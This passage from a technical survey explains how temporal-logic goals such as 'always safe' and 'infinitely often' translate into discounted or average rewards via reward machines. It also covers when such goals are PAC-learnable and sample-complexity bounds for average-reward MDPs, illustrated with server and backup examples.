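Suppose backup system A works forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never works. System B works at first, but each backup has one chance in 10,000 of being the last. The probability of infinitely many backups is 0.9 for A and 0 for B. At $\lambda=0.99$, however, the agent exits with probability 0.9 under A and about 0.99 under B, so the method ranks B higher. The ranking is right only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.9991, and a more reliable version of B would require an even higher value. Alur and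 colleagues report that in practice people simply set $\lambda$ to a large default value.

### What average reward can express

A finite wait doesn't affect a long-run average. To express "eventually recovered", a reward machine can give 0 points per step until the recovery and 1 point per step afterward. A run then averages 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of success. The tool scores 0.9 and the search scores 1. For "always safe", the machine gives 1 point per step until the first leak and 0 afterward. Alur and colleagues use these two machines to show that average reward can express reachability and safety. Neither machine depends on anything about the MDP except its labels.

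"Infinitely often" is harder to express. The simplest reward machine gives 1 point for each backup. A server that backs up every 100 steps then averages 0.01 points per step, while a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of backing up at every step forever and a 10 per cent chance of never backing up averages 0.9. But the server is certain to back up infinitely often and the gamble has only a 90 per cent chance, so the goal ranks the server higher. A machine with more memory could give 1 point per step whenever the last backup was at most 1,000 steps ago. This fixes the ranking for that server, but one that backs up every million steps would average only about 0.001, even though it also meets the goal.

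Alur and colleagues prove that every reward machine that reads only labels has this problem. Such a machine has finitely many states, so if every step is a backup, it must eventually repeat a loop of states. The same holds if no step is a backup. Every loop with constant backups must have a higher average reward than every loop with none, or the machine would misrank the two behaviors. Since there are finitely many loops, the difference is at least some fixed positive amount.

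Suppose a world takes the machine around a no-backup loop many times, then produces one backup, and repeats this forever. This run satisfies the goal, although its average reward is barely higher than that of the no-backup loop alone. A gamble that leads to constant backups with probability just below 1 has a higher expected average reward, but it is less likely to satisfy the goal.

### Why the reward needs memory

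A machine that reads only labels lacks information about states and actions. An ordinary reward function has that information, but it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example that this is not enough either. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step on the road it can keep driving or turn into the station, and from the station it returns to the road.

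A car that must visit a station exactly once does so correctly if it drives for a while, visits the station and then drives forever. Its average reward is the reward for a single step of driving. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so if the correct policy is optimal, the incorrect one is too. All transitions in this example are certain, so knowing the probabilities doesn't help. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving reward only in the one-visit state.

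The petrol station goal depends on a one-off event, but memoryless rewards can also fail for goals that don't depend on what happens in any finite initial period. Le and colleagues give an example in which a gamble may lead to constant success, while a safe option succeeds rarely but infinitely often. If the probabilities are unknown, no single memoryless reward ranks the options correctly for every possible set of probabilities. A huge bonus for each rare success doesn't help, because the successes could be rarer still.

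Their main theorem is that a reward machine reading the MDP's states and actions can express every omega-regular goal through its average reward. This answered a question Alur and colleagues left open. The construction is easiest to follow in the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

An end component of the product is a set of states, each with some permitted actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. With probability 1, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component. The run satisfies the goal if that component meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

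An agent rewarded just for being inside a suitable component may never achieve the goal. Suppose the agent can idle in one state or go to another, make a backup there and return. The two states together form a suitable component, so an agent that idled forever would collect full reward without ever making a backup. The machine of Le and colleagues therefore prescribes one action for each state, chosen so that an agent that follows them all satisfies the goal. It gives the agent 1 point per step until the agent departs from the prescribed actions, and nothing after that.

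If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a record of those seen and prescribes actions based on that record. After the agent departs from the prescribed actions, rewards can resume when it discovers a new transition. With probability 1, an agent that stays in one component eventually sees all of that component's transitions, and mistakes made before then don't affect the long-run average.

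The machine can be enormous, because it needs a separate state for every possible record. With five server states, two actions and two automaton states, the product can have up to 100 transitions, so there can be up to $2^{100}$ records, or about $10^{30}$. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

The encoding also passes the lenient test of expression. A policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the goal, and the best achievable values of the two are equal. So a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability. However, this does not give a number of samples that always suffices to learn such a policy.

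### How the results fit together

The results look contradictory only if we ignore what the reward may depend on:

| How rewards add up | What the reward may depend on | Goal | Does a translation exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Anything in the history | Eventually reach, or always safe | No |
| Average | Labels and a finite memory | Eventually reach, or always safe | Yes |
| Average | Labels and a finite memory | Infinitely often | No |
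| Average | Current transition only | Exactly once | No |
| Average | States, actions and a finite memory | Any omega-regular goal | Yes |

The third and fifth rows differ in what the designer knows when building the machine. In the third, one machine has to work for every MDP with the same propositions, and for any such machine there is an MDP whose gaps between backups are too long for it. In the fifth, the designer builds the machine for a known list of states and actions. If the backups are a million steps apart because the server passes through a million different states, the designer can give the machine enough memory to match. If they are far apart because a random event is rare, the machine can reward the agent for following a plan that is certain to lead to another backup, without waiting for the backup itself.

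The general reward machine is awkward to train with, because an agent that departs from the prescribed actions may never receive reward again. Many average-reward algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the product of the MDP and the reward machine often violates this assumption even if the original MDP satisfies it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* avoids the problem by covering only absolute liveness goals, which no finite stretch of bad behaviour can violate, in MDPs where the agent can always get from any state to any other. It constructs reward machines that keep every state in the product reachable from every other, so the agent can learn in one run without resets.

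"Infinitely often" and "eventually always" are absolute liveness goals, but "always safe" is not. Any achievable goal becomes an absolute liveness goal if we require it to hold only from some point on. This makes a safety goal much weaker, because "eventually always safe" allows any finite number of leaks.

### Which automata supply enough memory

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) examines when a reward can depend only on the state and transition of the automaton that defines the goal, with no additional memory. It finds that suitable Büchi automata supply enough memory, while Rabin automata in general do not. The rewards may use parameters tuned to the MDP, such as $\lambda$ in the method with the artificial exit, so the positive results do not conflict with the theorem on discounted rewards.

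For example, suppose a dispatcher sends each job to machine 1 or machine 2, and the goal is to eventually use only one of them. A Rabin automaton can express this goal with three states, one for the dispatcher and one for each machine. It accepts a run that visits one machine infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

The policies "always machine 1" and "always machine 2" both satisfy the goal of eventually settling on one machine. Hahn and colleagues require the rewards to rank policies as the goal does, so these two must score equally. If the reward depends only on the automaton's state, each job must then be worth the same on either machine. A policy that tosses a coin for every job therefore scores equally too, even though it never settles. This can be fixed by having the automaton also record which machine ran the last job, so that the reward can penalise switching. In general,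 though, converting a Rabin automaton into a type that works can multiply the number of states by a factor that grows factorially.

Büchi conditions do not have this difficulty. Any combination of two loops that each contain a good state also contains a good state, and any combination of two loops without good states contains none. A policy that mixes two successful policies therefore still visits good states infinitely often.

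The word "suitable" is necessary because a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express every omega-regular goal. For "eventually always stable", it would have to recognise the last crash when it happens. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can instead guess that the last crash is over, and it rejects the run if the server crashes again. In the product, this guess becomes an extra action, which the agent should take only when it can keep the server stable from then on. Automata whose guesses an agent can safely make in this way are called "good for MDPs".

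### Logic compared with rewards

LTL is not simply a more powerful language than rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. It considers only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. Producing the right ranking of all policies is more demanding than only getting the best policy right. Subramani and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, justify this stricter test by noting that training often fails to find the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

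One of their examples shows a limit of discounting. At each step, the agent either leaves the server running or, with probability $\alpha$, sends a command that shuts it down permanently. Under the goal "never go down", the policy's value is 1 if $\alpha=0$ and 0 for any $\alpha>0$. A discounted reward cannot reproduce this jump, because a small change in the policy changes the discounted value only slightly. The two update tools had almost equal discounted values for the same reason.

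The discounted reward still ranks the right policy first, so this failure is milder than the one with the repair tool. It matters mainly for a learner that stops at a nearly optimal score.

LTL can't express some preferences that rewards can. In a world without chance, a formula gives each deterministic policy a value of either 1 or 0, so it can't put three policies in strict order. If three policies keep a server up 100, 90 and 50 per cent of the time, at least two of them must tie. A discounted or average reward can rank all three. Average reward without memory ignores any difference confined to the first few steps, whereas LTL and discounted rewards can take it into account. The problem in the petrol station example has the same cause, and a reward machine fixes both.

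Some ongoing goals are hard to state in any of these languages. For example, "it must always be possible to restore the server from a backup" is about what the agent could do, not what it does. If the server never fails, the run may look the same whether or not the backup would have worked. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and prove that ordinary reward functions typically cannot express them. A designer could label the states from which a restore is possible, but that requires knowing which transitions are possible.

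Many server owners want both a strict condition and a good average, such as no leaks and as much uptime as possible. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* describes a way to combine the two for absolute liveness goals. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the condition, the agent looks for the one with the highest average reward. This avoids having to weight one aim against the other, but the strict condition must be one that can still be met after earlier failures, such as "eventually no more leaks".

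## Learning always, eventually and infinitely often from finite experience

A reward machine with enough memory, combined with the long-run average reward, can express "always safe" or "backups happen infinitely often" exactly. But the agent still has to find a good policy from limited experience, and for these goals no amount fixed in advance is always enough. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some number $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run decide whether the run satisfies the goal. "The data stays safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "the data is always safe" is not, because a leak can still happen after any number of safe steps.

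### Two worlds that look alike

Suppose a server has lost some files and the agent has two search tools. Each use of the good tool recovers the files with small probability $p$, and each use of the bad tool permanently destroys them with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing changes. The good tool is tool 1 in world 1 and tool 2 in world 2. The goal is to recover the files eventually. An agent that always uses the good tool achieves this with probability 1.

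Every policy keeps using one tool or the other, so eventually something happens. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent is using tool 1 at that moment. The two worlds behave identically until then, so $x$ is the same in both. The policy succeeds with probability $x$ in world 1 and $1-x$ in world 2. If the tolerance $\epsilon$ is below 1/2, no policy can be within $\epsilon$ of the best in both worlds.

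Now suppose the learner tries the tools $N$ times and nothing happens. This record is equally likely in both worlds, so it contains no clue about which world the learner is in. In at least one of the worlds, the learner then returns an acceptable policy with probability at most 1/2. The chance of such an empty record is at least $(1-p)^N$, so in that world the learner fails with probability at least half of that. A PAC guarantee requires the failure probability to be at most $\delta$:

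$$\tfrac12(1-p)^N\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the learner needs at least 22 samples at $p=0.1$, about 2,300 at $p=0.001$ and about 2.3 million at $p=0.000001$. The bound grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, although both worlds always have three states and two actions. So no formula that uses only the tolerance, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions can give a sample size that is enough for every $p$. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the bound also holds for a learner that can put a simulator into any state and try any action there.

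The same pair of worlds, with different labels, works for every LTL goal that isn't finitary. Every such goal allows a repeating pattern that, however long it has lasted, leaves open whether the goal will be satisfied. For "always safe", the pattern is one safe step after another, which satisfies the goal if it continues forever but not if a leak follows. For "eventually recovered", it is one step after another without recovery. In the relabelled worlds, the server repeats the pattern until something happens, after which one outcome satisfies the goal and the other violates it. Learning the goal is then exactly as hard as choosing between the two search tools. Alur and colleagues concurrently proved that at least one safety goal is not PAC-learnable, while the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers each non-finitary formula separately.

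The argument doesn't apply to a finite horizon, because very rare events hardly matter there. An event with probability $p$ per step happens within $H$ steps with probability at most $Hp$, so a learner can ignore events much rarer than $\epsilon/H$. If the goal covers all future time, the learner can't ignore an event however small $p > 0$ is.

Finitary goals can still take many samples to learn. The proof that they are learnable turns the goal into a reward of 1 point for success within $H$ steps, then applies a known algorithm whose sample bound includes a term with $H^4$. For example, "No leak in the next ten years" is finitary. At one decision a minute, $H$ is around 5.3 million and $H^4$ is close to $10^{27}$.

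### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms in one of the two worlds, each combining one of five published ways of turning LTL goals into rewards with one of three standard learning rules. They varied $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they repeated the training many times to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. They then recorded how many samples each algorithm needed to achieve this in 90 per cent of runs.

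For every $p$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The rise took more samples when $p$ was smaller. A second test, on a small grid with traps, gave similar results. Someone who doesn't know $p$ doesn't know which curve applies, so they can't tell from the number of samples alone how far to trust the learned policy.

But the algorithms did learn the goal in every environment tested, once they had enough samples. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only says that for any number of samples fixed in advance, there is some environment for which that number is too small. If everything that matters on a server happens at least once every few hundred steps, ordinary training may well find the right policy, but the trainer can't guarantee that without knowing this about the server.

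### Goals that a long prefix nearly settles

Discounted rewards also extend over an infinite run, yet they are PAC-learnable. In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues explain this with a general condition. Let $f(w)$ be the value that a goal assigns to an infinite run $w$. The goal is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance $\epsilon>0$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that

$$|f(w)-f(w')|\le\epsilon\quad\text{whenever } w \text{ and } w' \text{ have the same first } H \text{ steps.}$$

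Every goal with this property is PAC-learnable. The learner picks $H$ to suit its tolerance and ignores everything after step $H$. Treating the whole history so far as the current state, with a single reward at step $H$, gives an ordinary fixed-length task that known algorithms can solve. This construction proves that a finite number of samples is enough, but it is impractical because the number of histories is so large. With ten states and two actions, there are about $10^{597}$ possible histories of 459 steps. For discounted rewards, practical algorithms don't need to store histories.

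If a program can compute the value of any run to any desired accuracy, it reads only finitely many steps to do so, and the goal is uniformly continuous. The required $H$ is then computable too.

With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step $H$ is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the largest possible total is 100, and everything after step 459 is worth at most 1. A learner with a tolerance of 1 point can therefore ignore all later steps, which is why the goal is learnable. But this also means that what happens later barely affects a policy's value. A policy that runs the server perfectly for 459 steps and wrecks it at the next would have a discounted value less than 1 point out of 100 below that of a policy that runs it perfectly forever.

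Each run either satisfies an LTL goal or doesn't, so the goal can't be nearly settled in this way. Two runs whose values differ by less than 1 must have the same value, which means an LTL goal is uniformly continuous only if a fixed number of steps decides it completely. The uniformly continuous LTL goals are therefore exactly the finitary goals of the 2021 theorem.

Many published methods, including the artificial exit with parameter $\lambda$, replace an LTL goal with a discounted approximation. Yang and colleagues prove that one such approximation is PAC-learnable for any fixed setting of its parameters, and note that the same proof works for several others. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility result because the agent learns the approximation rather than the original goal.

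Geometric LTL changes the meaning of the formula instead. Each "always" or "eventually" has a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so "always safe" only requires safety until it expires. If that probability is 0.01, the first 459 steps determine the value to within 0.01. This is the same number of steps as for $\gamma=0.99$, because both amount to a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step. The agent can learn this goal, but it is weaker than the "always" the owner wanted.

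Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a goal that every run satisfies except one, which never settles into a repeating pattern. In a finite MDP, no policy with finite memory can produce that run with positive probability, so every such policy is optimal and a learner can return any of them. They know of no goal in the literature that is learnable for a similar reason.

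### Knowing how rare the rarest event can be

The lower bound depends on $p$, so a learner can work out how many samples it needs if it knows how small $p$ can be. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Then 6,905 tries of an action in a given state miss any one possible outcome with probability at most 0.001. With enough tries of every action in every state, the learner finds out which transitions are possible and can then estimate their probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) published an algorithm with a PAC guarantee that assumes a known minimum probability of this kind. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) stops when its time budget runs out and outputs a bound on how far its policy might be from the best. In the worst case this bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

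The assumption may be easy to check for a simulator, because the probabilities are in the code. But few owners of a real server could vouch that an accident either can't happen or has a probability of at least one in a thousand per step, as the assumption requires.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead use how quickly a run reveals its long-run behaviour. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, its run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set again and again. The $\epsilon$-recurrence time of such a policy is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, a run of $T$ steps has visited every state in one of these sets twice. The recurrence time of the MDP is the largest $T$ over all such policies. After that many steps,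 the states that the run has been revisiting are most likely the ones it will keep visiting forever.

If an update tool destroys the server with probability $p$ at each use, the recurrence time at $\epsilon=0.05$ is about 3,000 steps for $p=0.001$ and about 3 million for $p=0.000001$. Recurrence time therefore measures the difficulty that the numbers of states and actions don't reflect.

The algorithm, called ω-PAC, needs $T$ as an input. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold $k$, the algorithm assumes that taking that action in that state guarantees success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for $T$ steps from the initial state, updates the counts and repeats. This optimism draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. The algorithm stops when the policy can no longer reach such actions within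 $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy it returns is within $6\epsilon$ of the best. Up to logarithmic factors, the sample bound grows as $|S|^3|A|T^3/\epsilon^4$.

In one experiment, the agent had to visit two cells of a small grid infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time was only 19 steps. With $\epsilon=1/20$ and $\delta=1/10$, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal policy, and in a second experiment much smaller thresholds were usually enough. The guarantee is evidently very conservative, at least on problems this small.

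A known minimum probability $p_{\min}$ also gives an upper limit on the recurrence time:

$$T\le 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\epsilon/2)}{\log\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

With ten states, $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, $T$ is about 600 billion steps. It is this large because it has to allow for a policy that settles down only after ten unlikely transitions in a row. A lower value may be enough, but an owner who guesses one loses the guarantee.

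### Learning in the limit

If the owner knows neither number, a weaker guarantee is still available. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an agent can learn every omega-regular goal in the limit, meaning that with probability 1 the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

The method first translates the goal into an average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, it uses a PAC algorithm with discount factor $1-1/k$, tolerance $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$. In round 100, for example, these are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0001. The failure probabilities over all rounds add up to about 1.6. Because this sum is finite, with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

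The successful rounds eventually return only policies with the best average reward. If a policy's average falls short of the best by $\Delta$, its discounted value in a late round is lower by roughly $k\Delta$. This gap grows while the tolerance shrinks. Only finitely many policies take one fixed action in each state, so the tolerance eventually excludes all the inferior ones.

However, the data don't show when that point has been reached. In the earlier example of a slow migration, moving to the better set-up is optimal only when the effective horizon exceeds $1+1/p$. The effective horizon in round $k$ is exactly $k$, so if the migration has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing at each step, the wrong policy is optimal for the first million rounds. Later rounds also need more samples. Sample bounds for discounted learning grow with the cube of the effective horizon and the inverse square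 of the tolerance, so here they grow as $k^5$. By round 1,000, that is $10^{15}$ samples for each state-action pair, before constants and logarithms. Reusing estimates from earlier rounds would reduce this number, but it wouldn't establish a time by which the agent is certain to have learned the goal.

### When the agent can recover from every mistake

The two worlds with search tools are hard partly because destroyed files can't be recovered. Suppose instead that the bad tool only crashes the server, which then restarts, that the good tool never causes a crash, and that the goal is for the server to be eventually always stable. The policy "use tool 1 until there is a crash, then switch to tool 2 for good" succeeds with probability 1 in both worlds, without any training. It works because the goal allows the one crash that the agent may need to identify the bad tool.

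*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* covers absolute liveness goals in MDPs where every state stays reachable, so the agent can recover from early mistakes. In these MDPs, the agent can achieve such a goal either with probability 1 or not at all.

The automaton can still get stuck even if the server can't. The dispatcher's goal is to eventually use only one of two machines, and a Büchi automaton for this goal may commit to one machine and then reject any run that settles on the other. The paper therefore adds an action that lets the agent reset the automaton to its starting state at any time without changing the server. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset. Differential Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for average reward, then converges to an optimal policy in a single uninterrupted run.

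The penalty for resetting has to be large enough. If a policy resets once every 1,000 steps and earns a point on each of the others, its average reward stays positive unless the penalty is at least 999 points. Such a policy may never satisfy the goal, because it keeps starting again. The paper proves that some penalty is large enough for each environment, but the size needed depends on how rarely a policy can reset. The convergence result also doesn't specify how many samples are needed.

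The benchmarks were ten small problems, the largest with 15,426 product states. One comparison allowed no resets of the environment. For each problem, the researchers drew 200 random combinations of training settings for the new method and for each of two earlier methods based on discounting, and trained every combination for 10 million steps. On many of the problems, the earlier methods failed with every combination. On every problem, the new method achieved the goal with probability 1 with some combinations, though by no means all.

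In a second comparison, the researchers tuned every method by hand and periodically reset the environment for the two earlier methods. All three methods then learned optimal policies. The new method, still without environment resets, was the fastest on three problems and the slowest on three others. Its worst result was 16.4 seconds on a double grid, where the earlier methods took between 3 and 3.5 seconds. The reset penalty was 1 point on eight of the problems, 2 on another and 150 on the tenth, so a suitable value depended on the environment.

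Adding an average reward to such a goal can make the best policy perform the required action ever more rarely. Suppose the server earns 1 point per step except when it makes a backup, and backups must happen infinitely often. The best policy lets the gaps between backups keep growing, say from 10 steps to 100, then 1,000. It satisfies the condition with certainty and still has an average reward of 1. No policy with finite memory can do both, although one with long, fixed gaps can satisfy the condition with an average reward close to 1. An owner who wants a backup every week therefore has to specify that interval in the goal.

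### Recurrence under a constraint

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies an agent that maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while keeping the probability of visiting another set infinitely often at least $q$. For example, an owner who accepts some risk that security scans will stop might want the agent to maximise the probability that backups continue forever, provided that scans continue forever with probability at least 0.9.

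The constraint changes what kind of policy is best. Suppose a risky upgrade has an even chance of perfecting the server or ruining it, and the owner accepts a 10 per cent risk of ruin. The agent should upgrade with a total probability of 20 per cent. A policy that chooses afresh at every step with the same probability can't do this, because any probability above zero leads to an upgrade sooner or later. The agent can instead toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and stick to the result. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the constraint is achievable, a random choice between two policies is optimal. Both policies can be deterministic if they have one bit of memory, which lets them alternate between backups and scans.

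They also give a sample bound for learners that can query a simulator in any state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is of order

$$\frac1p+\frac{B}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the expected time before a run settles into the states it will keep visiting, and $p$ is a lower limit on certain non-zero transition probabilities. The learner has to know both. With $B=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the second term is 400,000. The first term is only 1,000 if $p=0.001$ but a million if $p=0.000001$, so rare events contribute little until they become very rare.

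Wagner and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the $1/p$ term. A server that backs up only once every million steps gets almost the same average reward for backups as one that never does. Under a recurrence objective, however, the first server is certain to succeed and the second is certain to fail, and the learner has to see the rare backup to tell them apart. The corresponding bound for average reward has no $1/p$ term and depends on $B$ and on how much the bias varies between states.

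## Learning the best long-run average from finite experience

A long-run average can depend on an event so rare that the learner never sees it. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) gives a three-state example that could describe a server. Fast mode earns 1 point per step but destroys the hardware with probability $1/T$ at each step, and a destroyed server earns nothing. The agent can also switch permanently to safe mode, which earns 0.5 points per step. However large $T$ is, fast mode has a long-run average of 0 and safe mode has 0.5.

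On another server, fast mode might be harmless, with an average of 1. Whichever mode the learner picks, its average is 0.5 below the best on one of the two servers. Because $T$ can be any size, no number of samples fixed in advance is always enough to tell the servers apart, just as with the two update tools and with LTL goals that no fixed number of steps can settle.

The problem disappears if the agent can repair the damage. If an accident takes the server down for 100 steps on average and happens once every million steps, the server is down 0.01 per cent of the time. In general, if recovery takes $D$ steps on average, accidents with a probability below $\epsilon/D$ per step lower the long-run average by less than $\epsilon$, so the learner can ignore them. A sample bound is therefore possible if it is allowed to depend on $D$.

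### Diameter, mixing time and span

Researchers measure this difficulty in three main ways. Suppose an agent runs a server in one of two data centres, East and West. At each step, the agent can leave the server where it is and collect that centre's reward, or try to move it to the other centre, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.001.

The diameter $D$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route. Here it is 1,000 steps.

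The mixing time of a policy is roughly how long the starting state has a large effect on where the policy is likely to be. More exactly, it is the number of steps after which the probabilities of being in each state differ from their long-run values by at most 1/2 in total, whatever the starting state. A policy that always tries to move has a mixing time of 347 steps, but one that always stays has an infinite mixing time because its state always depends on where it started. Bounds based on mixing time need a finite value for every policy, so they don't cover this example.

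The span $H$ (not the episode length here) is the difference between the highest and lowest bias of a Blackwell-optimal policy. It measures how many points are lost in total by starting in the worst state rather than the best. If both centres give 1 point per step, the best policy is to stay put, and $H=0$. If West gives 1 and East gives 0.5, the best policy is to move to West. Starting in East then loses 1,000 points on average, so $H=1{,}000$.

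With rewards between 0 and 1, $H$ is at most $D$, because an agent in a bad state can travel to a good one and lose at most 1 unit of reward per step. Zurek and Chen (2024) show in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* that $H$ is also at most three times the largest mixing time of any policy. Up to a constant factor, a bound in terms of $H$ is therefore at least as strong as the same bound in terms of $D$ or the largest mixing time.

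### From a discounted problem to a long-run average

The standard method solves a discounted problem whose discount factor depends on $H$. It applies to weakly communicating MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In these MDPs, the best average $g^*$ is the same from every starting state, and the best discounted value from any state is within $H$ of $g^*/(1-\gamma)$.

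We also need a lower limit on a policy's average. If we weight states by the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in them, its average discounted value is $g(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, as shown earlier. An average is never below the lowest value, so $g(\pi)\ge(1-\gamma)\min_s V_\gamma^\pi(s)$. If the discounted value of $\pi$ is within $\eta$ of the best in every state, then

$$g(\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\Big(\frac{g^*}{1-\gamma}-H-\eta\Big)\ =\ g^*-(1-\gamma)(H+\eta).$$

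For $H=100$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.1$, the method works as follows:

1. Set $1-\gamma=\epsilon/(2H)=0.0005$. This gives $\gamma=0.9995$ and an effective horizon of 2,000 steps.
2. In a simulator, try every action in every state $n$ times, and use the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities.
3. Solve the discounted problem for this estimated model, with $n$ large enough that the policy's true discounted value is within $\eta=H=100$ points of the best.
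4. Use that policy for the ongoing task. Its average is at most $0.0005\times200=0.1$ below the best.

Zurek and Chen's span-based paper sets $1-\gamma$ to $\epsilon/(12H)$, which gives an effective horizon of 12,000 steps here, because its proof uses an older version of the inequality with larger constants.

The discounted problem needs only a rough solution, since an error of 100 points is acceptable when values can reach 2,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the usual bound for discounted problems, (effective horizon)$^3/\eta^2$, gives 800,000 samples for each state and action. Zurek and Chen replace one factor of the effective horizon with $H$, reducing this to 40,000. In the worst case, chance can change a discounted return by about 2,000 points. But if the current state affects the future total by only about 100 points, good and bad luck in different stretches of the run partly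 cancel out, and the typical variation is around $\sqrt{100\times2{,}000}$, or 450 points.

In general, the total number of samples is of order

$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples, while doubling the span doubles it. With ten states and two actions, the formula gives 200,000 samples for a span of $H=100$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.1$. Zurek and Chen (2026) show in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that, apart from a constant, the only additional factor needed is $\log(|S||A|/\delta)$. They also prove that no method that decides in advance how often to try each action can do better by more than a constant factor. The constants may be large, though, since the paper's explicit bound for discounted problems has a factor of $37^2=1{,}369$.

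### Several regions with no way back

The server with a fast mode isn't weakly communicating, because the agent can't get from a destroyed server to a working one. Its span is 0, but learning can take arbitrarily many samples. Discounting also favours fast mode until the effective horizon exceeds $T+1$ steps, so choosing the discount factor from $H$ alone fails.

For such cases, Zurek and Chen add the transient time $B$, a limit on the average settling time like the one in the bound for recurrence objectives. The method then uses $B+H$ in place of $H$ and needs on the order of $|S||A|(B+H)/\epsilon^2$ samples, which no method can improve by more than logarithmic factors. In the example, $B=T$, so with $T$ equal to a million and $\epsilon=0.1$, the method needs on the order of 100 million samples per state and action. The owner also has to know an upper limit on $B$, which means knowing how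 long a harmful policy can run before the harm occurs.

### When nobody knows the span

The method first sets the discount factor from $H$, which the learner may not be able to find. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, give an example in which one set-up earns 0.5 points per step and the agent can always reach it in a single step. Another earns $R$ points per step but takes $1/p$ steps on average to reach. If $R$ is just below 0.5, the easy set-up is best and $H=0.5$. If $R$ is just above 0.5, the other is best, and $H$ is about 500 for $p=0.001$.

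To find $H$, the learner therefore has to know whether $R$ is above or below 0.5. If individual rewards are randomly 0 or 1, distinguishing a mean of 0.4999 from one of 0.5001 takes tens of millions of samples, and $R$ can be even closer to 0.5. Tuynman and colleagues conclude that no function of $|S|$, $|A|$ and $H$ bounds the number of samples needed to estimate $H$. Knowing the rewards exactly doesn't help in general. For any chosen number of samples, the span-based paper gives two four-state MDPs with known rewards, one with span 1 and the other with span $T$, that a learner cannot reliably tell apart using that many samples.

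But in the migration example, the choice that determines $H$ hardly affects the average. The learner doesn't need to know $H$ if it can find a good policy another way. Tuynman and colleagues estimate the diameter $D$ to within a factor of four and use that estimate in place of $H$. For small $\epsilon$, the number of samples is of order $|S||A|D/\epsilon^2$. Zurek and Chen (2026) get the same rate by finding the policy with the best average in the estimated model, without a discount factor or an estimate of $D$. But $D$ can be much larger than $H$. For the two data centres with equal pay, $D$ is 1,000 and $H$ is 0.

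Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, reach the rate based on $H$ without knowing it. With $n$ samples per state and action, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

$$(1-\gamma)H+\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)n}.$$

For $H=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the three terms are:

| Effective horizon | Loss from discounting | Noise at every horizon | Extra noise at long horizons |
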